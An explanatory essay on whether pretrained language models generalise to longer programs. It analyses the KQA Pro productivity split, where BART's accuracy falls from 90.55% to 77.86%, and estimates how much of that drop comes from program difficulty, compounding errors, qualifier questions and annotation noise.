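# Compositional generalisation to longer programs in pretrained language models: the productivity split and what its accuracy drop shows

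## Programs, composition and productivity

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. A person who has practised adding three numbers can usually add ten, and researchers in language processing want to know whether neural networks can generalise in the same way. One common test uses programs, which are sequences or trees of operations that a computer can execute. Researchers train a model to translate questions into short programs, then test it on questions that need longer programs built from the same operations. This way of dividing a dataset is called a productivity split, or length split. On the productivity split of KQA Pro, a dataset of questions about a store of facts, a pretrained model answered 77.86% of questions correctly, compared with 90.55% when the data was split at random.

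### From a question to a program

Semantic parsing means translating a sentence into a program or query. Take the question "How tall is the father of LeBron James Jr.?" Cao, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *KQA Pro*, pair each of their questions with a program in KoPL, a language of 27 functions that they designed for looking things up in a knowledge base. In KoPL this question becomes:

`Find(LeBron James Jr.)` → `Relate(father, forward)` → `QueryAttr(height)`

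`Find` returns the entity with that name. `Relate` follows the "father" link from that entity and returns LeBron James. `QueryAttr` looks up his height and returns 206 centimetres. The words in brackets are textual arguments, which the model has to infer from the question; a function's other inputs are the outputs of earlier functions. No function takes more than two such outputs, so every program forms a binary tree with the last function at the root. A sequence model can only produce strings, so Cao and colleagues flatten the tree into a string, placing each function after the functions it depends on. One special marker introduces each argument, and another separates the functions.

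To write these strings they used BART, a pretrained sequence model: a network that has already trained on large amounts of text and that researchers then fine-tune, or train further, on a particular task. BART has two halves. The encoder turns the question into vectors. The decoder writes the output one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a marker. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, given the question x and the tokens so far. If the reference program is y₁, y₂, …, yₙ, fine-tuning adjusts the network's weights to make this sum small:

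−[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

The last token, yₙ, is the end-of-sequence token, the symbol by which the model signals that its output is complete.

In training, the decoder usually receives the correct earlier tokens at every step rather than its own predictions, a practice known as teacher forcing. Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, gave their networks the correct tokens half the time and the networks' own outputs the other half. At test time, the decoder takes each token it produces as input for the next step until it produces the end-of-sequence token, so an early mistake stays in view of every later step. The model is never given trees or functions in this procedure, so if it treats `Relate` as a reusable operation, it learned to do so from strings.

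### Compositionality, and two things people mean by it

The principle of compositionality is that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. KoPL is compositional by design. `QueryAttr(height)` does the same thing to any entity it receives, whether that entity came from one earlier function or six. English is less strictly compositional, and idioms such as "kick the bucket" are the standard exceptions.

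On its own, the principle of compositionality rules out very little. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) points out that one could satisfy it by treating every sentence as a single part with its own meaning. The principle is also about languages, and doesn't specify what would make a speaker or a model compositional. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes process compositionality, where people actually carry out the step-by-step combination, from outcome compositionality, where their inputs and outputs merely look as if they did. Accuracy on a test set measures outcomes, so any claim about process needs further argument.

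Researchers test two more specific abilities, systematicity and productivity. Systematicity is the ability to handle new combinations of known parts, whatever their length. Suppose `Relate(father, forward)` appears in training only in questions that ask for a name, and `QueryAttr(height)` only directly after `Find`. Writing the three-step program above then requires systematicity, even though the program is no longer than others in training. Productivity is the ability to handle expressions longer or deeper than any seen before, by reusing known parts and rules. If no training program contains more than one `Relate`, a question about the height of someone's father's father requires productivity, because its program needs two.

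The second example also contains a new combination, in which one `Relate` feeds another. A longer program nearly always combines some familiar pieces for the first time, so a test of productivity usually tests systematicity as well.

### Where the demand for productivity comes from

This demand predates the networks it now applies to. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) took from Wilhelm von Humboldt the idea that a language can "make infinite use of finite means", and credited recent work on the foundations of mathematics with showing how. The means are recursive rules, which can apply to their own output and so produce sentences of any length from a short list of instructions. People can't process arbitrarily long sentences, so Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, which also depends on memory and attention. For example,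 "The man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out" follows the rules of English but is very hard to read.

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn used productivity to argue that the mind could not be a neural network of the kind that existed at the time. They argued that people can entertain indefinitely many thoughts, and that a finite mind can do this only by building complex representations out of simpler ones, by rule. In their view, the neural networks of the day had no representations with parts in this sense. They also argued that a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, can be given more memory, in the form of tape, without changing its program, whereas adding units to a network changes the machine itself.

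David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who defended neural networks, noted that people struggle with sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", and doubted that unbounded recursion was essential to human thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that other recursive sentences are easy ("the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat"), and that the hard ones strain mental resources and don't show a gap in knowledge. But they granted that no argument settles in advance whether a theory should set aside human limits, and they shifted their case mainly to systematicity, which doesn't require an unbounded capacity. For example, a native speaker who can say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat can also say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, while a traveller with a phrase book might be able to say only the first.

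The argument from productivity may not need language to be infinite. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Compositionality* (2004, revised 2025), Bryan Pickel and Zoltán Gendler Szabó remark that people constantly understand sentences they have never met, and that this is enough to need explaining. A productivity split does not need infinity either, since it goes only some way past the training data. Pickel and Szabó also raise a difficulty that Fodor and Pylyshyn did not face. Large language models handle novel sentences, and researchers are still investigating whether they do so by anything like compositional rules. If they do not, productive behaviour can exist without compositional processing, and success on longer expressions is weaker evidence for such processing than Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed in 1988.

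By the late 2010s there were many tests of compositionality for neural networks but little agreement about the results. Hupkes and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to researchers meaning different things by "compositionality", and divided it into five properties with a test for each: systematicity, productivity, substitutivity, localism and overgeneralisation. Substitutivity means that replacing a word with a synonym should leave the output unchanged. Localism concerns whether a model works out the meaning of a part independently of its surroundings, as one can replace (2 + 3) by 5 in 14 − (2 + 3) without changing the result. Overgeneralisation is the tendency to apply a rule even to its exceptions, like the language learner who says "goed", and Hupkes and colleagues take it as a sign that the learner has the rule. The scheme caught on, and Sinha, Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2024)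 organise their account of the field around it in *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models*, treating productivity and length generalisation as the same thing. They also caution that most datasets for testing systematicity and productivity are synthetic and may miss the variety of real problems.

### Splits and scores

A random split assigns examples to the training and test sets by chance, so both contain the same mix of short and long examples. A high score shows that the model can handle new examples of a familiar kind. In a productivity split, researchers train the model on short examples and test it on longer ones. The accuracy drop is accuracy on the random split minus accuracy on the productivity split, in percentage points.

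Hupkes and colleagues built both kinds of split for PCFG SET, an artificial task in which the input describes nested functions to apply to a string, such as reversing or repeating it. They trained on inputs with up to eight functions and tested on inputs with nine or more. A transformer, the same type of network as BART but without pretraining, got 92% of outputs right on the random split and 50% on the productivity split, a drop of 42 points. On a systematicity split, where four chosen pairs of functions never occurred together in training, the same kind of network scored 72%.

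An accuracy drop compares scores on different test questions, so it may partly reflect a difference in difficulty. Hupkes and colleagues found that longer inputs were harder for their networks even when training had included inputs of the same length. They therefore also compared networks trained with and without long inputs at each length, and those trained only on short inputs still did worse at almost every length.

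A figure also depends on what counts as a correct output. Exact match accepts a program only if every token equals the reference. Answer accuracy executes the program and checks the answer, whatever the program's form. Consider "Who is taller, LeBron James or LeBron James Jr.?", with this reference program:

`Find(LeBron James)`, `Find(LeBron James Jr.)` → `SelectBetween(height, greater)`

A model that writes the two `Find` calls in the opposite order gets the right answer but fails exact match. The order of inputs also does not matter for KoPL's `And` and `Or`, which take the intersection and union of two sets. A program with k such operations can therefore have up to 2ᵏ equally correct forms, only one of which passes exact match. Longer programs can contain more of these operations, so exact match can exaggerate an accuracy drop unless the wording of the question makes the reference order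 predictable.

Answer accuracy overestimates how often a model writes the correct program, because a wrong program can still return the right answer. For example, if the question is whether the father of LeBron James Jr. is taller than 180 centimetres, a model might mistakenly write 190 in the program instead of 180. The program would still return "yes", because he is 206 centimetres tall. On yes-or-no questions, even a badly wrong program has a fair chance of returning the right answer.

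Cao and colleagues list their parsers alongside systems that output only an answer, so the KQA Pro figures must be answer accuracy. They also found that the choice of metric matters in practice. In one case they examined, BART's sequence of functions was semantically correct and very different from the reference, although the program as a whole still contained an error.

### Four kinds of length

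"Longer" could refer to the words in the question, the tokens in the output, the program length (the number of function calls) or the nesting depth (the number of nested operations on the longest path through the tree). Small changes to the question about LeBron James Jr.'s father affect these measures differently. The token counts below treat each word, function name and marker as one token and exclude the end-of-sequence token. BART's counts are higher because it splits some words into smaller tokens.

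| Question | Input words | Output tokens | Program length | Nesting depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How tall is the father of LeBron James Jr.? | 9 | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| Can you tell me how tall the father of LeBron James Jr. is? | 13 | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| How tall was the father of LeBron James Jr. in 2019? | 11 | 21 | 3 | 3 |
| Who is taller, LeBron James or LeBron James Jr.? | 9 | 16 | 3 | 2 |
| Who is taller, LeBron James Jr. or his father? | 9 | 23 | 4 | 3 |

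The polite wording adds four words to the question but doesn't change the program. Adding a date adds six output tokens but no function call, because KoPL has a version of `QueryAttr` that takes a condition as extra arguments. The comparison between father and son has as many calls as the opening question, but its tree is shallower because its two `Find` calls are on separate branches. The last question is again nine words long. Its program has the most calls and tokens in the table because it finds the son twice, once for himself and once to reach his father, but it is no deeper than the first program.

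Program length also depends on the notation. KQA Pro's questions average 14.95 words and their KoPL programs 4.79 function calls, but the same questions written in SPARQL, a widely used query language for this kind of data, average 35.52 tokens. In SCAN, the dataset of navigation commands that Lake and Baroni introduced, the four-word command "jump around left thrice" requires 24 actions, while some nine-word commands require only 25.

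A productivity split has to sort programs by one of these measures, and the others correlate with it only loosely. A split by number of function calls can put programs in the test set that are no deeper than those in training, and even some that have fewer tokens.

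## How the KQA Pro productivity split is built and what it found

KQA Pro's productivity split puts the longest programs in the test set, so its result depends on what makes a KoPL program long. The programs follow a small grammar and can get longer in only a few ways.

### What the functions do

KoPL programs run on a knowledge base that Cao and colleagues extracted from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It holds 16,960 entities, such as LeBron James, and 794 concepts, such as "basketball player", which group entities. It also holds links between entities, values such as heights, and 309,407 qualifiers, which are facts about other facts. For example, the Cleveland Cavaliers drafted LeBron James, and a qualifier adds that this happened in 2003.

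KoPL has 27 functions. `Find` and `FindAll` start a branch of the program, with `FindAll` fetching every entity. Nine filters narrow a set. One keeps the members of a concept, four test an attribute and four test a qualifier, with separate versions for text, numbers, years and dates. `Relate`, `And` and `Or` bring the total to 14. The remaining 13 functions return answers, such as a name, a count, an attribute, the larger of two things, or a "yes" or "no".

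Cao and colleagues' grammar for KoPL allows the 13 asking functions only at the end of a program. Most questions need one of them, and yes-or-no questions need two, because one function fetches a value and the next checks it. The rest of the program consists of the 14 functions that find, filter, follow links and combine. A program of ten functions therefore has at least eight of these, so most of a long KQA Pro program describes entities rather than asking about them.

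Here is a program of five functions, for the question "When did the Cleveland Cavaliers draft the father of LeBron James Jr.?"

| Step | Function and textual arguments | Input from | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `Find(LeBron James Jr.)` | none | LeBron James Jr. |
| 2 | `Relate(father, forward)` | step 1 | LeBron James |
| 3 | `FilterConcept(human)` | step 2 | LeBron James |
| 4 | `Find(Cleveland Cavaliers)` | none | Cleveland Cavaliers |
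| 5 | `QueryRelationQualifier(drafted by, point in time)` | steps 3 and 4 | 2003 |

Step 3 changes nothing here because the only candidate is the father, who is human. Filters matter more when a name is ambiguous, since `Find` can then return several entities. Cao and colleagues deliberately made this common by adding 3,000 entities that share a name with another one. Step 5 finds the fact that LeBron James was "drafted by" the Cavaliers and returns the date attached to it.

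This order, in which each function follows the ones it depends on, is called post-order. A string in post-order needs no brackets because each function takes a fixed number of inputs. One can run it from left to right while keeping a stack of unused results. Step 1 puts a result on the stack, and steps 2 and 3 each replace the top result with a new one. Step 4 takes no input and adds a second result, and step 5 uses both. If a model left out step 4, step 5 would be one input short and the program would fail.

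### How a question gets longer

Cao and colleagues generated each question together with its program, in two stages. In the locating stage, they described an entity or a set of entities, and in the asking stage, they chose what to ask about it. The simplest of the seven ways to locate something are to give its name or its concept. Others add a condition on an attribute or a relation, or join two conditions with "and" or "or". The nine ways to ask include "how many", "which of these two is larger" and "when did this become true".

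The seventh way of locating, recursive multi-hop, is the main source of long programs. It takes a description that mentions an entity by name and replaces the name with another description. Suppose the question is how many basketball players the Cleveland Cavaliers drafted. Its program has four functions:

`Find(Cleveland Cavaliers)` → `Relate(drafted by, backward)` → `FilterConcept(basketball player)` → `Count()`

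("Backward" means that the program goes from the team to the players, against the direction in which the knowledge base stores the fact.) Now replace the team's name with a description: the basketball team that had more than 3,000,000 social media followers in 2021. The program grows to seven functions:

`FindAll()` → `FilterNum(social media followers, 3000000, >)` → `QFilterYear(point in time, 2021, =)` → `FilterConcept(basketball team)` → `Relate(drafted by, backward)` → `FilterConcept(basketball player)` → `Count()`

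The last three functions are the same as before. The first four could also start a much shorter program, such as one that returns the team's name. A training set of short programs can therefore contain every piece of the long program without containing the pieces in this arrangement.

The generator samples a question type, a target entity and a set of conditions, and builds the English question, the KoPL program and the SPARQL query at the same time. It keeps only questions with a single answer. For example, it rejects "What is the population of Akron?" because the knowledge base has figures for several years, but accepts the question if it specifies a year.

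The generated English is stiff, with phrases like "For the human that is the father of LeBron James Jr." Cao and colleagues therefore paid crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rewrite every question without changing its meaning. The workers saw a flowchart of the program alongside each question and could have a question removed from the dataset by marking it as confusing. Five other workers then checked each rewrite. Cao and colleagues rejected it if more than two of the five thought the meaning had changed, if its average fluency rating was below 3 out of 5, or if it was too close to the original wording.

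KQA Pro thus combines synthetic programs with human wording. The generator can extend a program by rule to any length, but a person has to understand the resulting question and restate it without dropping a condition. The model receives only the restatement.

### Which programs count as long

The finished dataset has 117,970 questions. Their programs have a mean length of 4.79 functions. The most common length is four, which accounts for 28.42% of programs, and only 1.24% have more than ten.

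Cao and colleagues made the random split in the proportions 8:1:1. In the productivity split, they divided the long programs equally between the validation and test sets. These are the sizes they report:

| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 94,376 | 11,797 | 11,797 |
| Productivity split | 106,182 | 5,899 | 5,899 |

The second row adds up to 117,980, ten more than the dataset contains. A training set of 106,172 would make the total exact, so one digit is probably a misprint. Either way, the model trains on about 12% more questions than in the random split. The validation set consists of long programs too, so anyone who uses it to choose settings or decide when to stop training is basing those choices on performance on long programs.

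Cao and colleagues don't give the length that separates short programs from long ones. They mention going from programs of length 4 to length 5, but only as an example of productivity. The public code for the BART parser doesn't give the cutoff either, since it loads ready-made training, validation and test files and doesn't divide questions by length.

If the split sorts programs by their number of functions, the published figures put the boundary between training and test programs somewhere between five and ten functions. Every program needs at least two functions, one to find something and one to ask about it. Four is the most common length, at 28.42% of programs, so programs with two, three or four functions make up at most 85.26% of the dataset. The training set holds 90%, so it must include some programs with five functions or more. The validation and test sets hold the other 10%, and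 only 1.24% of all programs have more than ten functions. Even if all of those are in the validation and test sets, about seven in eight of the programs there have ten functions or fewer. Most test programs are therefore at most twice as long as the longest training program.

Cao and colleagues probably sorted the programs by length and cut the list at 90%. The training set is almost exactly 90% of the data, and putting every program above a fixed number of functions in the other two sets would be unlikely to produce that share. If so, some programs of the boundary length are in training and others of the same length are in the test set, and those test questions don't require generalisation to longer programs.

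The boundary would be easy to estimate from the public data. According to yuancu's *Dataset Card for KQA Pro*, a copy of the dataset's documentation on GitHub, the training and validation files of the random split include a program for every question. Those files are a random 90% of the dataset, so counting the functions in each program would show roughly where the longest tenth begins. Rebuilding the exact split is harder because the public test file doesn't include programs, and the documentation doesn't show how programs of the boundary length were divided.

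### The parser

Cao and colleagues used BART-base, the smaller of the two standard versions of BART, with about 139 million parameters. They tried several learning rates and chose 0.00003 for BART's own weights, using validation accuracy. They describe no separate settings for the productivity split. By default, the public code makes 25 passes over the training data in batches of 16 questions. It also allows up to 500 tokens per program, a limit that is unlikely to have cut off even programs of more than ten functions.

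Because separate software executes the programs, BART doesn't need to have learned LeBron James's height, only how to write a program that looks it up. This is a large advantage over systems that predict the answer directly. About 30% of the answers in the random split's test set never occur in training. Cao and colleagues tried three direct-prediction systems on the whole dataset, and these got between 0% and 0.06% of the questions with unseen answers right. BART got 89.59% of them right, only slightly below its overall score.

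The best of those systems answered 35.07% of questions correctly on the random split as a whole. BART did almost as well when it wrote SPARQL (89.68%) as when it wrote KoPL. A recurrent network without BART's pretraining, trained on the same examples to write KoPL, scored 43.85%.

To see how well people do, Cao and colleagues drew 200 questions from the random split's test set and asked experts to answer them by searching the knowledge base. The experts got 195 right (97.50%). Those questions had the usual mix of lengths, so this is not a human score for the productivity split. Nobody has published one, and experts might well make more mistakes on questions with eight or nine steps.

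### The fall from 90.55% to 77.86%

BART's accuracy is 12.69 points lower on the productivity split than on the random split, and its error rate more than doubles, from 9.45% to 22.14%. With 5,899 test questions, the random choice of questions could move the score by about a point in either direction, which is too little to explain the drop. How much the score would vary if the model were trained again is unknown, because Cao and colleagues report only one figure for each split.

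The KQA Pro paper also breaks the scores down by question type. The types overlap. For example, a question that counts the players a team drafted in a certain year is a multi-hop, qualifier and count question. The human scores in the last column come from the 200 questions in the random split.

| Type | Questions it covers | Random split (%) | Productivity split (%) | Drop (points) | Human (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
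| All | every question | 90.55 | 77.86 | 12.69 | 97.50 |
| Multi-hop | require several linked steps through the knowledge base | 89.46 | 77.86 | 11.60 | 97.24 |
| Qualifier | involve a fact about a fact, such as the date of a draft | 84.76 | 61.46 | 23.30 | 95.65 |
| Comparison | compare two or more entities by size or time | 95.51 | 93.61 | 1.90 | 100.00 |
| Logical | take the union or intersection of two sets | 89.30 | 77.88 | 11.42 | 98.18 |
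| Count | ask how many entities fit a description | 86.68 | 79.17 | 7.51 | 83.33 |
| Verify | have "yes" or "no" as the answer | 93.30 | 89.01 | 4.29 | 95.24 |
| Zero-shot | have an answer that never occurs in training | 89.59 | 76.04 | 13.55 | 100.00 |

The overall drop of 12.69 points hides large differences between question types. Accuracy on comparison questions hardly changes, even though their programs are also longer than those in training. Accuracy on qualifier questions, already BART's weakest type on the random split, falls by 23.30 points, and the model gets almost two in five of them wrong.

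The multi-hop score on the productivity split is identical to the overall score, so it adds no information. The two rows probably cover the same questions, because the public scoring code counts a question as multi-hop if its program contains `Relate` or any of the ordinary filters, and a long program would almost always need at least one of these.

The score in the verify row may overstate how often the model writes a correct program. The public prediction code writes "no" whenever a program returns nothing, and "no" is the right answer to about half of the yes-or-no questions. If the published scores come from the same code, programs that return nothing would still be marked correct roughly half the time on these questions. A score of 89.01% would then correspond to a noticeably lower share of correct programs.

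The drop in the zero-shot row is only slightly larger than the overall drop. A model that writes programs has little trouble with unseen answers, and longer programs don't seem to change that. The human column is the least precise, since only about two dozen of the 200 questions ask for a count. The low human score on those questions may just mean that counting entities by hand is tedious.

For the random split, Cao and colleagues also report BART's accuracy by number of hops, counting relations, attributes, qualifiers and comparisons all as hops. Asking whether LeBron James Jr. or his father is taller can count as four hops: one relation, two heights and a comparison. Accuracy was 92.4% with two or three hops, 87.71% with four or five, 86.41% with six or seven, and 86.51% with eight or nine. Questions with more hops are somewhat harder for BART even when it has trained on others like them,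 but accuracy changes little beyond four hops.

### The conclusion Cao and colleagues drew

Cao and colleagues conclude from the drop in accuracy that compositional generalisation in pretrained language models needs more research, and they offer KQA Pro as a dataset for it. They discuss the result in one paragraph and don't say which mistakes BART made on the longer programs.

The experiment is solid enough evidence that a fine-tuned BART-base does clearly worse on KQA Pro's longest programs after training only on shorter ones. The conclusion about pretrained models in general goes further than the experiment supports. BART-base was the only model tested on the split, and it is tiny by 2026 standards. The recurrent network and the SPARQL version of BART were not run on it, so the experiment can't show whether pretraining makes the drop smaller or larger, or whether a different notation for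 the same questions would have helped.

### Later work on KQA Pro

Some of the same researchers soon returned to the dataset in *GraphQ IR* (Nie, Cao and colleagues, 2022). They had BART write an intermediate language that reads more like English, which a compiler then translated into a query. This raised accuracy on the random split to 91.70%, and the gain was largest on questions with unseen answers. They did not report a score for the productivity split.

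They did categorise their parser's remaining mistakes, which Cao and colleagues had not done systematically. The parser got 979 test questions wrong, and they examined a random sample of 100. In 28 cases the error was in the dataset. For example, one question was about newscasts that last 110 minutes, but its reference query was for newscasts that do not. In 27 cases the question's wording didn't match the name in the knowledge base, such as "kid's movie" instead of "children's film". In another 13 the parser expressed the right relation in a form that the knowledge base lacks, for example by looking up Uzbekistan's capital when the fact is stored as Tashkent being the capital of Uzbekistan. Only the remaining 32 differed in meaning from the question, such as giving the date someone started their studies as their graduation date.

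So on the random split, most of the errors in this sample had little to do with composing functions. If faulty annotations are as common among all 979 errors, they lower the parser's accuracy by about 2.3 points, and no parser could be expected to reach 100%. Without the same analysis of the productivity split, we can't tell whether the additional errors there are programs with missing or misplaced steps, or the same problems with names and annotations in questions that contain more of both.

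Nie and colleagues tested compositional generalisation on another dataset, GrailQA, which has a ready-made test set of new combinations of familiar parts. Plain BART got 81.1% right on familiar kinds of questions and 31.6% on new combinations. With the intermediate language, it got 87.4% and 49.5%. Both drops are far larger than the one on KQA Pro, even though GrailQA doesn't select its new combinations for their length. But the datasets also differ in their questions and query languages, so the figures don't show that new combinations are harder than longer programs. The gain from the intermediate language shows that changing the output language can recover a good part of such a loss, though nobody seems to have tried this on KQA Pro's longer programs.

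No later results on the KQA Pro productivity split have been found. One likely reason is that the documentation yuancu reproduces describes only one division of the data into training, validation and test files, and asks researchers to email their test predictions to Cao for scoring. Researchers would have to obtain or approximate the original productivity split before they could compare a newer model with the 77.86%.

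## How much of the KQA Pro drop comes from unseen length

The 90.55% accuracy on KQA Pro was measured on questions of every length, while the 77.86% was measured on roughly the longest tenth. The 12.69-point drop therefore mixes two effects, because long programs may be harder for any parser and this parser had not trained on them.

### The missing control

Separating the two effects takes one more number: the accuracy, on long programs only, of the parser that trained on the random split. Call it c. The drop then divides into two parts:

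12.69 = (90.55 − c) + (c − 77.86)

The first part is the accuracy lost because long programs are harder, even for a parser that has trained on them. The second is the accuracy lost by leaving them out of training, and only this part concerns generalisation to longer programs. This second loss would be about ten points if c were 88%, and about two if c were 80%.

Cao and colleagues don't report c, and nobody else seems to have published it. Hupkes and colleagues had already made the equivalent comparison on PCFG SET by testing networks trained with and without long inputs at each length. On KQA Pro, the parser trained on the random split would be a good comparison because its training set contains four-fifths of all questions, including about 9,400 of the 11,800 that the productivity split holds out.

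The public files that yuancu documents are enough to compute c. One would find the length at which the longest tenth begins, train BART on the random split's training file, and score it on the long questions in the validation file. There should be about 1,180 of these, enough to measure c to within about two points. Anyone who needs to choose training settings should use a set-aside portion of the training questions, so that the validation questions are used only for the final score.

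The closest published figures are BART's scores on the random split broken down by number of hops, which fall from 92.4% at two or three hops to 86.51% at eight or nine. If accuracy on the longest programs matched accuracy on the questions with the most hops, c would be about 86.5%. Greater difficulty would then explain four points of the drop, and unseen length would explain the other eight to nine points.

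This is a rough substitute for the real control. Functions such as `Find` and `FilterConcept` lengthen a program but probably don't count as hops, so the questions with the most hops are not exactly those with the longest programs. Cao and colleagues also don't give the number of questions in each group, but they do say that 4.7% of KQA Pro's questions require at least five hops. If they counted hops the same way for that figure, the groups with six or more hops contain at most about 550 test questions in total. The last group might then have only a few dozen, and its score could easily be off by several points.

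### What small errors add up to

One can also estimate c by assuming that BART gets each function in a program right with the same probability p, independently of the others, and that a single wrong function makes the answer wrong. Accuracy on programs with L functions is then pᴸ.

The average program has 4.79 functions, and BART answers 90.55% of questions correctly. This gives a per-function accuracy of p = 0.9055^(1/4.79), or about 0.979, which is about one mistake in every 49 functions. The table shows the accuracy expected for longer programs at the same rate.

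| Program length | Predicted accuracy (%) | Drop explained (points) | Drop left over (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 86.5 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| 8 | 84.7 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| 9 | 83.0 | 7.6 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 81.3 | 9.3 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 78.0 | 12.6 | 0.1 |

This hypothetical parser has no trouble with composition, since it is no more likely to get the tenth function wrong than the first. It still loses between seven and ten points on programs of nine or ten functions, because longer programs contain more functions to get wrong. More than half of the published drop could arise this way.

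For compounding to explain the whole drop, the test programs would need about twelve functions each, and they are almost certainly shorter. Only about one in eight of the programs outside the training set has more than ten functions. Even if all the others had exactly ten, that eighth would have to average about 26 functions to bring the overall average up to twelve. (Working with average lengths is slightly inaccurate, since the average of pᴸ over many lengths is not quite pᴸ at the average length. With p so close to 1, the difference is a fraction of a point.)

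The assumptions behind pᴸ are more doubtful than the arithmetic. One is that mistakes are isolated slips, which has some support. Nie and colleagues examined a sample of 100 errors, of which 28 came from faulty annotation. They could fix 61 of the other 72 by changing a single element of the parser's output. However, their parser generated a different language from KoPL and was trained on the random split, so the errors on KQA Pro's longest programs could still be of another kind.

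The assumption that every added step is equally likely to cause an error fits the data less well. If mistakes compounded hop by hop, accuracy of 92.4% at two or three hops would imply about 76% at eight or nine, ten points below BART's actual score. One possible reason is that some mistakes don't become more likely as programs get longer. Even a long KoPL program has only one or two asking functions, so the added length gives a parser no extra chances to misunderstand what the question asks for. If half of BART's errors were of this kind and the other half compounded, the prediction for nine functions would rise from 83% to about 87%.

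The assumption that one wrong function ruins the answer is also too strict. *HopPG* (2023) describes a system for another dataset that writes a program for one hop, runs it, and uses the result to write the next. In 60.2% of the cases where the first program was wrong, the second program and the final answer were right. BART has fewer chances to recover, because it writes the whole KoPL program before any of it runs, and a wrong early function usually passes the wrong entities to the later ones. But the answer can still be right if a wrong filter happens to keep the right entity.

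Other research doesn't provide a standard rate of decline either. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) covers systems that infer a program from example inputs and outputs. With every method the researchers used, accuracy fell more steeply with program length on the paper's list-processing tasks than on Robustfill, a set of string-editing tasks. This is probably because a useless step in the list tasks both uses up one of a limited number of steps and changes the data for all later steps.

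Assuming full compounding at nine or ten functions, c is between 81% and 83%, while the hop figures put it near 86.5%. Unseen length would then account for about three to nine points, or roughly a quarter to two-thirds of the published drop. The upper half of that range seems more likely because the hop figures were measured on a real parser and show accuracy levelling off. Neither estimate is precise enough to replace the control.

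### Long questions are a different mix of questions

Selecting questions with long programs also raises the share that are multi-hop. Cao and colleagues count 73.7% of all KQA Pro questions as multi-hop, and in the productivity split's test set the share is probably 100%. But multi-hop questions are only a little harder than average for BART, which got 89.46% of them right on the random split. A test set of only multi-hop questions would therefore explain about one point of the drop.

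BART scores 77.88% on logical questions in the productivity split, almost the same as its overall score. Perhaps nearly all of the long programs contain an `And` or an `Or`, since joining two descriptions is an easy way to make a program long. This wouldn't explain much more of the drop, because BART scored 89.30% on logical questions in the random split, close to its multi-hop score.

Qualifier questions, BART's weakest type, could matter more. If they are more common among long programs, their larger share explains some of the overall drop. Cao and colleagues don't report how common they are in either test set, but the published scores limit how large this effect can be. On the productivity split, BART got 38.54% of qualifier questions wrong and 22.14% of all questions wrong. Qualifier questions can therefore make up at most 57% of that test set, because otherwise their errors alone would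 exceed the total. Even with that share, BART's accuracy on the random split implies an overall score of at least 87.2%, so a larger share of qualifier questions can explain at most 3.3 points of the drop.

The share of test questions that involve qualifiers (facts about facts) also affects where the problem lies. If it is 40%, those questions account for 70% of BART's errors, and BART gets 88.8% of the others right. BART would then be coping quite well with longer programs, except those that involve qualifiers. If the share is only 20%, BART gets 82.0% of the other questions right, and the difficulty is much more general.

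It isn't clear why accuracy on qualifier questions falls so much with length, but longer questions may simply contain more qualifiers. "When did the basketball team that had more than 3,000,000 social media followers in 2021 draft LeBron James?" has two, the year of the follower count and the date of the draft, while a short question usually has room for only one. If every short qualifier question had one qualifier and all of BART's errors on these questions came from it, BART would handle a qualifier correctly 84.76% of the time. It would then get about 72% of questions with two qualifiers right and 61% of questions with three. Its actual score on the productivity split was 61.46%. Both assumptions exaggerate the effect, and long questions may average fewer than three qualifiers. Still, errors would again be compounding, this time over qualifiers instead of functions, and counting the qualifiers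 in the public programs would show how much of the drop this explains.

Qualifiers are also easy to get wrong for reasons unrelated to composition. The parser has to infer a qualifier's exact name from everyday wording, as in the question about a graduation date that Nie and colleagues' parser got wrong.

### Faults in the questions

Faulty annotation caused 28 of the 100 errors that Nie and colleagues examined, and ambiguous wording caused 27. If that sample is representative, these problems together affect about 4.6% of the test questions in the random split.

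There are reasons to expect more of these faults in long questions. A crowdworker who restates a ten-function question has more conditions to preserve, and a rewrite could pass the check even if two of the five reviewers thought its meaning had changed. *How Proficient Are Large Language Models in Formal Languages?* (2024) reports a loosely similar problem with the language model GLM-130B, which was given examples and asked to turn KoPL programs into questions. When the examples differed in structure from the program, the model tended to leave out descriptive details on longer inputs. Crowdworkers had an easier job because they had a flowchart, and they may have eliminated many of the worst long questions by marking them as confusing. Nobody has shown whether the noise in KQA Pro grows with length.

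If both kinds of fault became more common in proportion to program length, they would affect about 8.6% of nine-function questions and explain four points of the drop. The compounding estimate already covers these points, because the error rate used to calculate p includes errors due to faulty questions. The faults would also lower c by about as much as they lower the 77.86%. Such noise therefore makes long questions look harder for every parser but has little effect on the estimated drop from unseen length, provided that c is measured.

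### Influences that make the drop look smaller

Differences in difficulty and noise can make the drop look more like a failure to generalise than it is, but several features of the experiment have the opposite effect because they raise the 77.86%.

The parser for the productivity split trained on about 12% more questions, which probably helped only slightly. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019) reports that all of its models scored above 95% on a random split of CFQ, its dataset of generated questions and database queries, even with a tenth of the training data. KQA Pro's human wording is more varied, so extra examples may help more there, but 12% is still a small increase.

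The validation set of long programs may have helped more. In an early version of the KQA Pro paper, Cao and colleagues say they kept the version of each model that did best on the validation set. If they did the same for the productivity split, they chose the version of BART that was best at programs longer than those in its training set. Someone with only short programs could not make that choice and might end up with a worse parser.

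Any test programs of the boundary length, which are no longer than the longest ones in training, probably raise the score too.

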